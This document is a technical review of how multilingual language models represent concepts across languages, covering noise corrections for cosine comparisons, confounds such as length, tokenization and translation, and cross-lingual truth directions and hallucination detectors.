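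The clearest evidence concerns the amount of training data. Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text per language, and average similarity between languages rose at every step. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which gives a score of 1 when two sets of activations differ only by an offset, a rotation and a uniform change of scale. The models had 39 million parameters at the two smaller amounts and 125 million at the two larger ones, so the rise from 10 to 100 megabytes combines the effects of model size and data. The other two increases come from data alone.

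The same paper's abstract also claims that alignment strengthens with model size, but the paper's results do not separately establish this. English and Chinese Goldfish models had a similarity of 0.82, while a pair of Pythia models more than ten times larger had a similarity of 0.70 on the same sentences. The Pythia models also differ from the Goldfish models in design and training text, so this comparison does not show that size reduces alignment.

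The mixture of training languages can matter more than model size. OLMo-2 has about four times as many parameters as EuroLLM, yet patching with averages over other languages worked less well in it, and activations from English copying were clearly stronger. The earlier study that varied the proportion of English showed that a balanced mixture does not prevent sharing. The tokenizer also affects alignment, and its effect is easy to mistake for that of scale. Von Rad and colleagues changed alignment considerably by changing the tokenizer while keeping the number of parameters and the training budget fixed.

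### From words and facts to abstract concepts

Shared facts can come with shared word meanings, but only partly. For facts that a model knew in two languages, von Rad and colleagues found the 100 neurons that contributed most in each language. They ablated one language's neurons and measured how much less probable the correct answer became in the other. As a baseline, b, they ablated neurons for a different fact. With d_own as the drop from ablating a language's own neurons and d_cross as the drop from ablating the other language's, the degree of sharing is

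(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of neurons mattered equally. The value was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenizers. It did not rise consistently for Chinese. So much of what the models needed to recall a fact remained specific to one language, even where alignment between whole sentences was high.

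None of these studies followed a direction for truth, sentiment or refusal through training. The closest test in natural language is the sentence task in the encoder experiments, where a classifier trained in English could judge an abstract relation in French, namely whether one sentence follows from another. But fine-tuning on the English examples may have created the direction, so the result does not show that one existed beforehand. The Othello model does form a shared representation of something that no token states, but the probes were nonlinear and can succeed without a common direction. Languages may still come to share nouns early in training and a truth direction much later, or only in part.

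Instruction and safety training come after the stages that EuroLLM's checkpoints cover, so researchers cannot use those checkpoints to study how a model learns to refuse harmful requests in several languages. In the earlier experiments, encoders fine-tuned in English used the new skill in other languages, but the aligned Othello models did not, so refusal taught mainly in English may or may not transfer. The result may depend on whether training changes computations that all languages use or only the steps that produce English output.

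## How surface differences distort cross-language comparisons

A sentence and its translation can differ in length, script and number of tokens, and any of these differences can affect a measured concept direction. The resulting error can make two languages' directions look more similar or less similar than they are. Suppose the true sentiment directions of two languages have magnitude 1 and are perpendicular, but positive messages are longer than negative ones in both languages. If this adds the same length-related component to both measured directions, also of magnitude 1 and perpendicular to the sentiment directions, their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Now suppose the two languages share one sentiment direction exactly, but positive and negative messages also differ in topic, and the topics involved are different in each dataset. If this adds components of magnitude 1 that are perpendicular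 to each other and to the sentiment direction, the cosine is again 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore possible whether the languages share their sentiment direction completely or not at all.

### Would a second sample give the same direction?

A direction estimated from a small sample also contains sampling error. Said and colleagues measured this error for sentiment in English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. Each dataset had 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics. One message in each pair expressed pleasure and the other expressed annoyance. The Hausa and Yoruba messages came in four versions: native writing, human translations from English, machine translations from English, and native writing translated into English and back. The study tested AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

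The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer. They then split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, computed a difference-in-means direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions. The split-half agreement is the average cosine over 100 random splits. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group, so the groups could not agree merely because they covered the same topics.

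The table shows the agreement for native writing at the final token, with the accuracy of a linear probe at the same layer in brackets. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85 (98.3%) | 0.70 (76.7%) | 0.10 (62.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87 (100%) | 0.76 (80.8%) | 0.40 (68.3%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 (99.2%) | 0.60 (80.8%) | 0.19 (62.5%) |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 (96.7%) | 0.59 (86.7%) | 0.33 (74.2%) |

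In Gemma 4 E2B, two samples of Yoruba messages gave almost perpendicular directions, yet a probe classified Yoruba messages better than chance. Said and colleagues suggest that different topics may contain different cues, each good enough for classification, but they did not test this. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that a new sample would give the same direction.

Across twenty different choices of selection topics, English always had the highest final-token agreement and Yoruba the lowest, in all 77 comparisons with results for all three languages. These comparisons reuse the same 25 topics, so they are far from independent. The agreement values varied widely. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, for example, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. In each language, three writers covered separate blocks of topics, so a difference between topics may be a difference between writers.

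Probe weights were less reproducible than differences in means in all 23 combinations of model, language and reading method that the researchers could compare. In Gemma 4 E2B, probe weights from two halves of the English data had a cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.86 for the difference-in-means directions. So a cosine of 0.5 between English and Hausa probe weights would be about the same as the cosine between two English samples.

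### Correcting a cosine for noise

Split-half agreement makes it possible to estimate how far noise alone lowers the cosine between two languages. Suppose the estimate from half the data is the true direction, with length 1, plus a perpendicular error with squared length v. If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, their cosine is r = 1/(1 + v). Using all the data halves v, so the reliability of the full estimate is

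g(r) = 1/(1 + v/2) = 2r/(1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores. If two languages have exactly the same true direction, the expected cosine between their full estimates is

√(g(r₁) g(r₂))

If split-half agreement is 0.80 in one language and 0.25 in the other, the reliabilities are 0.89 and 0.40. If the true directions are identical, the expected cosine is √(0.89 × 0.40) = 0.60. An observed cosine of 0.60 would therefore be no evidence that the languages differ, and one of 0.30 would suggest a true cosine of about 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

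If both languages had an agreement of 0.80, the expected cosine would be 0.89. Noisier data in one language can alone lower it from 0.89 to 0.60. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' finding that probe directions are less similar for lower-resource languages, and noise alone could produce that pattern.

Low similarity is more informative when both measurements are reliable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used the same formulas to study which questions models answer differently when irrelevant text precedes them. Split-half correlations averaged 0.73 on one benchmark, but correlations between different models were near zero, so noise could not explain the lack of agreement.

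The correction assumes that each language has a single true direction and that errors are equally large in both halves. It also assumes that these errors are unrelated to each other, to the true direction and to the errors in the other language. Said and colleagues warn that activations may not meet these conditions. A confound that recurs in both halves, such as sentence length, counts as signal and makes the direction look more reliable than it is. Errors shared by two datasets raise the cosine between their directions. In all 15 comparisons, for example, the directions from native Hausa or Yoruba writing and from its round-trip translation had a higher cosine than the formula allows for identical directions, because one text came from the other.

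The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that the product of the two estimated reliabilities was often zero or negative, which leaves the correction undefined. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of attention components in models, treats effects with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and does not take a small correlation as evidence of no relationship. By that standard, the native Yoruba directions in the table are too noisy to compare with anything for two of the four models. The only real remedy is more data, and under the assumptions above, raising the reliability of a full estimate from 0.40 to 0.80 takes six times as many pairs.

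### Sentence length

Parallel text doesn't remove the effect of length. Long English messages usually have long translations, so both languages' directions contain the same length component, which makes the directions look more alike.

To detect confounding by length, Said and colleagues averaged the two messages in each pair, so that sentiment would largely cancel out, then built a length direction by contrasting pairs above and below the median word count. They excluded any layer where the length and sentiment directions had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more. Without this rule, they would have used layer 2 for Yoruba in AfroLlama when averaging activations over all tokens. The sentiment direction there was highly reproducible, with a split-half agreement of 0.943 on the selection topics, because it measured almost purely length, and its overlap with the length direction was 0.997.

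This may be partly because the averages included special tokens added to every text. If one of these tokens has an unusually large activation, it contributes more to the average for a short message than for a long one. The 0.15 limit is also somewhat arbitrary. When Said and colleagues varied it from 0.10 to 0.25, the chosen layer or whether a result was available changed in 8 of 24 combinations. Matching the lengths of the positive and negative messages in advance would remove the need for a limit.

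Averaging over tokens, known as mean pooling, also distorts comparisons between whole texts. As Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain, token activations contain a large common component, which averaging preserves while the differences between tokens shrink. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

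where ρ is the squared length of the part that varies between tokens divided by that of the common part. With ρ = 40, two unrelated texts of 20 tokens each have an expected cosine of 0.33, and two texts of 100 tokens each have one of 0.71.

In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity across English–French sentence pairs and 33% across English–German pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variation when Mitra and Kumar measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, the measure used on the Goldfish models in the previous section. The scores were close to 1 for both language pairs, which they interpret as genuine convergence. But they calculated the scores only at tokens that appear in both sentences, and their formula doesn't subtract the average activation, so identical tokens and the common component may account for much of the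 similarity.

Mitra and Kumar also argue that length effects make models appear to use English as a pivot, because English needs few tokens. Their formula implies the opposite, since shorter texts have lower expected cosines. They include Wendler and colleagues in this criticism, but that group's main evidence came from the logit lens and did not depend on averaged activations. For difference-in-means directions, the common component cancels, so length matters mainly when it differs between the positive and negative examples.

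### Topic

If the positive and negative examples differ in topic, the direction reflects that difference in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer questions. The difference in means between the two classes included information about the questions' topics and how current they were. A probe's direction concentrated more on the opening words of the model's refusals. Difference in means may be more reproducible than probe weights, but part of the direction it reproduces can reflect topic.

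Parallel text keeps topics the same across languages, but it doesn't balance them between the positive and negative examples. If the English dataset has pleased messages about holidays and annoyed messages about bills, its translation will too, and the directions estimated from both datasets will include the contrast between holidays and bills. Writing a positive and a negative message on each topic balances the topics. Testing the direction on topics not used to estimate it then shows whether the result depends on particular topics.

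### Tokens per word

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the same content can need very different numbers of tokens in different languages, even with the same tokenization method. When a word is split into several tokens, its information is spread over several positions, and the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. At a given layer, the model may therefore be at an earlier stage of processing a language whose words are heavily split, which could make that language's concept direction look weaker or different.

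In Said and colleagues' data, words averaged 1.14 tokens in English, 1.78 to 2.03 in Hausa and 2.57 to 2.95 in Yoruba. Split-half agreement followed the opposite order, highest in English and lowest in Yoruba. But these are only three languages, and they also differ in grammar and in how much text the models saw during training. Testing more models on the same three cannot separate these possible causes.

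One control is to use only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) did this for pairs of words in eight Germanic and Romance languages. The filter removes differences in how words are split, but it skews the sample toward common words and would leave few examples in a language such as Yoruba. Training otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, as von Rad and colleagues did, is a stronger test but takes much more compute.

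### Script and borrowed words

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so researchers can change the script without changing the language. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared 30 sentences in both scripts, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences. The test used sparse autoencoders on five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Overlap is again the shared fraction of all distinct features, counting only those active at the last token.

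| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase in the same script or language | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase in different Serbian scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in different Serbian scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. But if both versions activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.58 means that 27% of each version's features are missing from the other, even though the words are the same. Script could therefore account for some of the difference between Arabic and English features. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in the two scripts fell from about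 0.42 to 0.21.

Karne kept token counts similar across the scripts, so differences in length are an unlikely explanation. But both scripts are common in everyday use, which gave the models plenty of opportunity to learn that the two are equivalent. A language whose speakers rarely use a second script may show a larger effect. The study also compared whole sets of features, so it doesn't show whether a particular concept direction carries over from one script to the other.

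Borrowed words can make concept directions look more similar across languages than they are. For example, "super" expresses approval in both English and German, so a probe trained on English messages might respond to that token without detecting sentiment in general. Names and numbers can have the same effect if they occur more often in one class. Repeating the transfer test without examples that contain shared tokens shows how much the result depends on them.

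### Translation artefacts

Translated text differs from native text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that translations tend to be simpler and more conventional, and that simple classifiers can recognise them and even identify the original language. Language models also encode this difference. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), a linear probe on an ordinary fine-tuned model's representations distinguished translated from native text with 82.4% accuracy. Translations from English may therefore make a concept direction look shared across languages because they preserve English ways of expressing the concept. They may also be so uniform that the direction looks more stable than it would in native text.

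Said and colleagues compared native Hausa and Yoruba directions with those from the other three versions. Across 15 combinations, the median cosine was 0.338 for human translation, 0.398 for machine translation and 0.756 for round-trip translation. The evidence for a real change in direction is nevertheless stronger for machine translation than for human translation. The low cosines for human translation may partly reflect noise, since its directions had the lowest split-half agreement of any version in 14 of the 15 combinations. The noise correction compares each observed cosine with the value expected for identical directions. For human translation, the 95% interval for the shortfall from that value included zero in all 12 comparisons where an interval was available. For machine translation, the interval lay entirely above zero in 7 of 15.

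In Yoruba, final-token directions from machine translations were more reproducible than those from native writing in all four models, for example 0.57 compared with 0.40 in Gemma 4 E4B. A study based on machine translation could therefore overestimate how stable a direction is in native Yoruba writing. The most direct control is to compare both versions, as Said and colleagues did.

### Prompt templates and token position

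Many experiments place each text inside a prompt, and the wording of the prompt can affect the direction. Ahmad and colleagues used one fixed template that asked for a one-token verdict, and note that their results may not extend to longer reasoning or open-ended answers. If the instructions are also translated, a difference between languages may arise because the translation slightly changed the question. Estimating the direction with several wordings in each language shows whether it differs more between languages than between wordings.

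Results also depend on which token's activation the experimenter reads. A sentence's last token may be a full stop, a whole word or part of a word, and the last word is often a verb in Turkish but rarely in English. Mean pooling avoids choosing one position, but it introduces the length effects described above and includes tokens that come too early to reflect the whole sentence. In Said and colleagues' main analysis, final-token directions were more reproducible than mean-pooled ones for English and Hausa in every model, while the results for Yoruba were mixed.

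Chat models offer a more uniform position for comparison. Their templates surround the user's message with special tokens, including markers that end the message and introduce the assistant's answer. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that these tokens appear in every prompt and that their position relative to the message boundary doesn't depend on the message's length. *COSMIC* (2025) reads refusal directions at the last five positions before the answer, where the model is preparing its first token. Wang and colleagues likewise use tokens at the end of the instruction, such as the marker that closes it in Llama 2.

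The template token is the same in every language, so an activation read there does not directly reflect the message's last word, its script or the number of tokens it is split into. The template's constant contribution also cancels in a difference in means. But attention carries information from the message to the template token, so differences in length, tokenization, topic and translation quality can still affect the activation.

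The concept a direction represents may depend on the token position where activations are measured. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, while activations at the template tokens that follow grouped prompts by whether the model refused. If a model recognises harmful requests equally well in English and Yoruba but refuses fewer of them in Yoruba, the directions measured at the template tokens could differ even if the languages share a direction for harmfulness.

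In layers close to the output, the activation may also contain the first word of the answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the ten tokens that Qwen3-1.7B's refusal direction promoted most were all versions of "as", a common opening for its refusals. A refusal in another language would begin with a different word, so late-layer directions could differ between languages even if the model represents the decision to refuse in the same way. Comparing earlier layers, and reading activations at both the message's last token and the template, helps separate differences in the opening word from differences in how the model represents refusal.

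### Choosing a layer

Trying 30 layers and reporting the highest cosine tends to overestimate similarity, because the highest value is likely to be high partly by chance. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias, but the choice can be unstable. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, Said and colleagues' procedure picked 12 different layers across 18 usable splits of the topics, compared with 5 across 20 for English.

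Using English's best layer for every language can understate how well another language represents the concept. In Llama-3B, the first layer that Ahmad and colleagues selected for their correction was 14 for Portuguese and 16 for Arabic. But if each language uses its own best layer, the cosine between their concept directions also reflects how activations change between layers. Comparing both languages at the same layer, and reporting the results for every layer, makes such differences visible.

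### Random and text-only baselines

Interpreting a cosine requires a baseline. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the simplest one, for random vectors with no preferred direction. Their cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

Real activations have preferred directions. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and therefore subtracted a baseline measured separately for each model and layer. With a baseline of 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 is only halfway between unrelated and identical.

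Difference-in-means directions have no common offset, but they can still lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. If they varied evenly within only 50 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Swapping the positive and negative labels within randomly chosen pairs and recomputing the directions gives a more realistic baseline. With parallel text, making the same swaps in both languages preserves any similarity that comes from shared content unrelated to the concept. As a related control for their rotation, Ahmad and colleagues scramble the pairing of claims with their translations.

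For probes, the corresponding baseline is the text-only floor described earlier. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses a probe's result as the share of the range above that floor:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On Marks and Tegmark's statements comparing numbers, a text-only classifier reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so even a perfect probe would provide almost no evidence about how the model represents truth. Refusal tests have a similar problem when a model already refuses nearly every request. Training on the number comparisons and testing on statements about Spanish–English translations was more informative. The text-only classifier scored 49% and the published probes scored 97%, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and 100%.

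Comparisons between languages need two text-only baselines. A text-only classifier trained and tested in Yoruba shows how much a Yoruba probe could learn from wording, and one trained in English and tested in Yoruba shows how much could transfer through shared tokens. Neither result is a strict limit, since a better text classifier could score higher.

### What a sound comparison reports

- the split-half agreement of each direction, with each topic kept in one half, and the cosine expected from noise alone
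- the source of the texts in each language, with native writing alongside translations where possible
- the length of the positive and negative examples, and the number of tokens per word in each language
- the prompt wording and the token position, with results for at least one alternative to each
- results across layers, and the separate data used to choose any single layer
- a random baseline that reflects the model's real activations, and text-only baselines within and between languages

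## Truth directions across languages

A truth direction found in English can fail on other English statements, so its failure on Arabic statements isn't necessarily due to the change of language. Negation is one cause of failure within English. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the statements included negations. According to Ahmad and colleagues, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger and colleagues, 2024) describes this by distinguishing a general truth direction from a polarity-sensitive one that reverses under negation.

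If t_G is the general direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one, the difference between true and false statements is

affirmative statements: d = t_G + t_P

negated statements: d = t_G − t_P

When t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, these two differences are also perpendicular. A direction estimated from claims like "Chicago is in Canada" then can't separate true from false among claims like "Chicago is not in Canada". Averaging the two differences recovers t_G.

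This affects comparisons between languages. Suppose English and Turkish share t_G exactly, but their polarity-sensitive directions are unrelated and as long as t_G. With affirmative claims only, the two languages' truth directions would have a cosine of 0.5. Researchers could discover the shared t_G by adding negated claims in both languages, but not by using parallel text alone.

### Eight models judging the same claims

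Ahmad and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of truth directions across languages. They gave 1,500 claims, half of them true, to eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each claim appeared in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims come from BMLAMA-53, a multilingual collection of facts, and follow 18 templates such as "[X] shares border with [Y]". False claims have the wrong name in place of [Y]. The templates all cover encyclopedic facts, although the paper's abstract mentions fact-checked news. 73% of the claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, and no template contains a negation.

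All eight models judged claims better in English than in the other languages on average. The mean AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 before rounding. The worst case was Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing, compared with 0.857 in English. A linear probe trained on the model's Arabic activations reached 0.871, so the activations contained information about which claims were true that the model's answers did not reflect.

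A technical fault can look like this kind of failure. DeepSeek-67B first scored 0.501 in Chinese because its tokenizer discarded all non-Latin script, which made every Chinese prompt identical. With a working tokenizer, it scored 0.855.

### Weaker encoding and poorer read-out

A model can judge claims worse in a second language because its activations hold less information about truth, or because its output layer recovers less of what they hold. Let P be the AUROC of a probe and H that of the model's own verdict, with E for English and X for the other languages. Then

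H_E − H_X = (P_E − P_X) + [(P_X − H_X) − (P_E − H_E)]

The term P_E − P_X measures weaker encoding. It is 0.026, calculated from the unrounded values for English (0.935) and the other languages (0.910). The term in square brackets measures poorer read-out. It is 0.021, the difference between how far the verdict falls below the probe outside English (0.086) and in English (0.066).

The paper's average non-English AUROC for DeepSeek-67B, 0.861, appears to be wrong, because the model's seven language scores average 0.830. With 0.830, the overall gap is 0.050, of which 0.026 is encoding and 0.024 is read-out. The table uses 0.830 for DeepSeek-67B and applies the same formula to each model.

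| Model | Gap | Weaker encoding | Poorer read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.130 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.045 | 0.051 | −0.006 |
| Llama-70B | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

Few individual models show the near-even split seen in the average. Llama-3B and Mistral-7B account for about three-quarters of the total read-out loss, and the three largest models have almost none. The models also differ in family and training data, so size may not explain the difference.

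A probe trained on 750 labelled claims can learn regularities of the dataset, for instance that claims naming a certain official language are usually true. The model's output layer has had no such training. In the split, anything the probe learns this way counts as something the model encodes about truth. Ahmad and colleagues ran eleven controls, but none was a text-only baseline. The 0.021 is a difference between languages, so regularities common to all the languages would largely cancel out of it, but they could inflate the 0.066 in English.

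Some of the read-out loss outside English may also come from the prompt, which gave instructions in the claim's language but required the model to answer in English, with TRUE or FALSE. Repeating the test with Arabic answer words would show how much of the loss in Arabic comes from this switch between languages.

### Deriving the shift and the rotation

Poorer read-out is the part that intervening on activations might repair. Ahmad and colleagues' method, RoSh, moves activations in another language to where the model's later layers would receive the English ones. It corrects an offset and a rotation but leaves gain unchanged.

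Let x_i be the activation for claim i in language L, written as a row, and y_i the activation for the same claim in English. RoSh looks for a rotation R and a shift c that minimise

Σ ‖x_i R + c − y_i‖² subject to RᵀR = I

For any fixed R, the best shift makes the two averages coincide, so c = μ_E − μ_L R. Substituting this gives the full correction:

x′ = (x − μ_L) R + μ_E

To find R, subtract each language's mean from its activations and stack the results as the rows of two matrices, A for language L and B for English. A rotation preserves lengths, so

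‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM), where M = AᵀB

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation is the one that makes tr(RᵀM) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ_j ≥ 0. This turns the trace into

tr(RᵀM) = Σ σ_j (UᵀRV)_jj

UᵀRV is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when all its diagonal entries are 1, which happens when

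R = UVᵀ

In 1966, Schönemann published this solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It also gives the rotation that Zhou and colleagues used to align separately trained models.

In the invented example from the first section, truth lies on the first axis in English and on the second in Arabic. The mean is (0, 0) for English and (5, 5) for Arabic, M has rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), and R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Subtracting the Arabic mean from the true Arabic claim at (4, 7) gives (−1, 2), and the rotation takes this to (2, 1), the same point as its English translation. The calculation uses information about which claims are translations of each other, but not the truth labels.

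In a real model, 750 claims can determine the rotation in at most 749 of 3,072 or more directions, and the rotation is arbitrary in the rest. The arbitrary part has little effect, since at most 1.7% of the squared length of a new claim's vector lay in those other directions. In the two models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, choosing the solution closest to no rotation changed the AUROC by less than 0.001.

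RoSh does use labels to choose its layers. For each language, the researchers tried the correction at every second or third layer between 15% and 97% of the model's depth and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the fitting data. They then repeated the search with that correction in place, choosing up to three layers. The correction acts only at the token where the model gives its answer.

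### How much the correction recovers

RoSh raised the average non-English AUROC from 0.823 to 0.859 on 750 claims not used for fitting. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that this closes 75% of the gap on average, or about 68% with the lower DeepSeek figures. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims that a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%.

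The AUROC improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and no combination lost more than 0.005. In Arabic, Llama-3B improved from 0.523 to 0.841, while Mistral-7B improved only from 0.585 to 0.674 and DeepSeek-67B only from 0.642 to 0.658.

Mistral-7B's AUROC in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, well above its English score of 0.834. Restoring the English arrangement alone would probably not make Portuguese judgements better than English ones. Portuguese may have scored higher because the layer search used labels to optimise its verdicts, while English had no comparable tuning. Some of the improvement that closed the gap may therefore be a general gain in read-out, which English could also have had with similar tuning.

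The controls test which parts of the method matter. Each score is an average over the eight models and seven languages.

| Intervention | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Shift and rotation (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| None | 0.820 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| RoSh's map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
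| Rotation fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The score without intervention is slightly lower here than the 0.823 above, apparently because these averages include the lower DeepSeek figure.

The unconstrained map uses the same pairs of claims but can also stretch and shrink directions. With 750 pairs in thousands of dimensions, this extra freedom made it perform worse than no correction. A rotation fitted to scrambled pairs performed much worse still, which confirms that the correspondence between claims matters. RoSh's gains over no intervention (0.033) and over the shift alone (0.019) are better measures of how well it works than its gain over this harmful rotation.

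RoSh is reversible, so it deletes nothing from the activation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the improvement therefore can't come from removing distracting information. But a rotation could still move that information into directions that later layers don't use, which would affect the verdict much as deleting it would.

They also compared RoSh with latent-space intervention, a method by Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) that trains an autoencoder at each layer to align languages in a shared space. On KLAR, a factual question test, RoSh raised accuracy outside English by an average of 5.63 percentage points over three models, compared with the 0.44 that Ghorbanpour and colleagues reported for their method. Agreement with the English answers rose by 5.48 points with RoSh and 1.02 with latent-space intervention. On mParaRel, a second benchmark, agreement rose by 2.24 and 0.27 points respectively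 in the one model with results for both methods. The two methods used different splits of the data, and RoSh started from lower accuracy in all three KLAR models, which left it more room to improve. Still, the gains show that RoSh helps with more than judging statements TRUE or FALSE.

The main experiment has other limits. Its non-English claims are translations made by filling templates, and some are ungrammatical, such as Polish sentences that use the nominative "Bułgaria" where the grammar requires another case. All the results come from one prompt asking for a one-word verdict. The method needs parallel claims in every language it corrects. Each probe was trained and tested in the same language, so the study doesn't measure whether a truth probe trained in English works in other languages.

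### Why the angle to the read-out says little

In the RoSh study, the angle between the truth direction and the direction the output layer reads was close to 90° in the final layer for every language, including English, where the verdicts were good. Random directions in so many dimensions would be at about the same angle, so this measurement doesn't distinguish a working read-out from a failing one. An earlier version of the study had attributed poor read-out in Arabic to a right angle between the two directions, but the researchers withdrew that claim after measuring the angle.

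What matters is the distance between true and false claims along the read-out direction, relative to the scatter of individual claims along it:

separation = (u · t) / σ_u

Here u is the read-out direction, t is the difference between the mean activations of true and false claims, and σ_u is the standard deviation of the score within each class. Suppose u has length 1, t has length 20, and their cosine is 0.05, an angle of 87°. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by 1. If σ_u is 0.25, the AUROC is 1.00 to two decimals, but if σ_u is 2, it is 0.64. The angle between u and t could therefore be the same in another language as in English, while the AUROC is much lower.

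### Detecting a model's own errors in another language

Other studies test whether a model's activations indicate that its own answer is wrong, an error researchers call a hallucination. This task is related to judging a given claim, but it differs because the model gives different answers and makes different mistakes in each language.

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested six models on 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were wrong. Their detector was a small neural network that used changes in hidden states and attention between layers, and the probabilities of the generated tokens. It can therefore succeed in a second language even if the two languages have no common truth direction.

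| Model | English, trained on English | English, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on Arabic | Arabic, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.439 | 0.789 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.734 |

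Detectors trained in one language and tested in the other had a lower AUROC than detectors trained in the test language, by an average of 0.12 when tested in Arabic and 0.13 in English. The models differed widely. Phi-4-mini's detectors worked almost as well in the other language, while SILMA's ranked right and wrong answers in the wrong order more than half the time. Alansari and colleagues attribute the weak transfer in SILMA and ALLaM to their focus on Arabic, which may have left the two languages less well aligned. They rescaled each feature separately in each language before testing, so simple offsets and differences of scale are unlikely causes.

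TruthfulQA makes it harder to compare truth directions across languages. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had the benchmark professionally translated into four languages, and they note that many of its questions concern the United States. Six instruction-tuned models gave truthful answers 76.5% of the time in English, 72.2% in Spanish and 55.1% in Basque, according to a trained judge model. A detector applied to another language therefore encounters a different proportion of errors as well as different activations. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also found machine translation adequate for scoring models' answers, but it may not be adequate for measuring directions, since Said and colleagues' results for Hausa and Yoruba suggest that translation can change a direction.

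*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) covered a wider range of languages with a more complex detector, an ensemble of classifiers that follows activations through all the layers. On translated questions and answers from the HaluEval benchmark, the detector's AUROC for Mistral-7B was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. For Llama-2-7B, the scores were 0.985, 0.958, 0.884 and 0.762. Scores were lower in languages with less available text.

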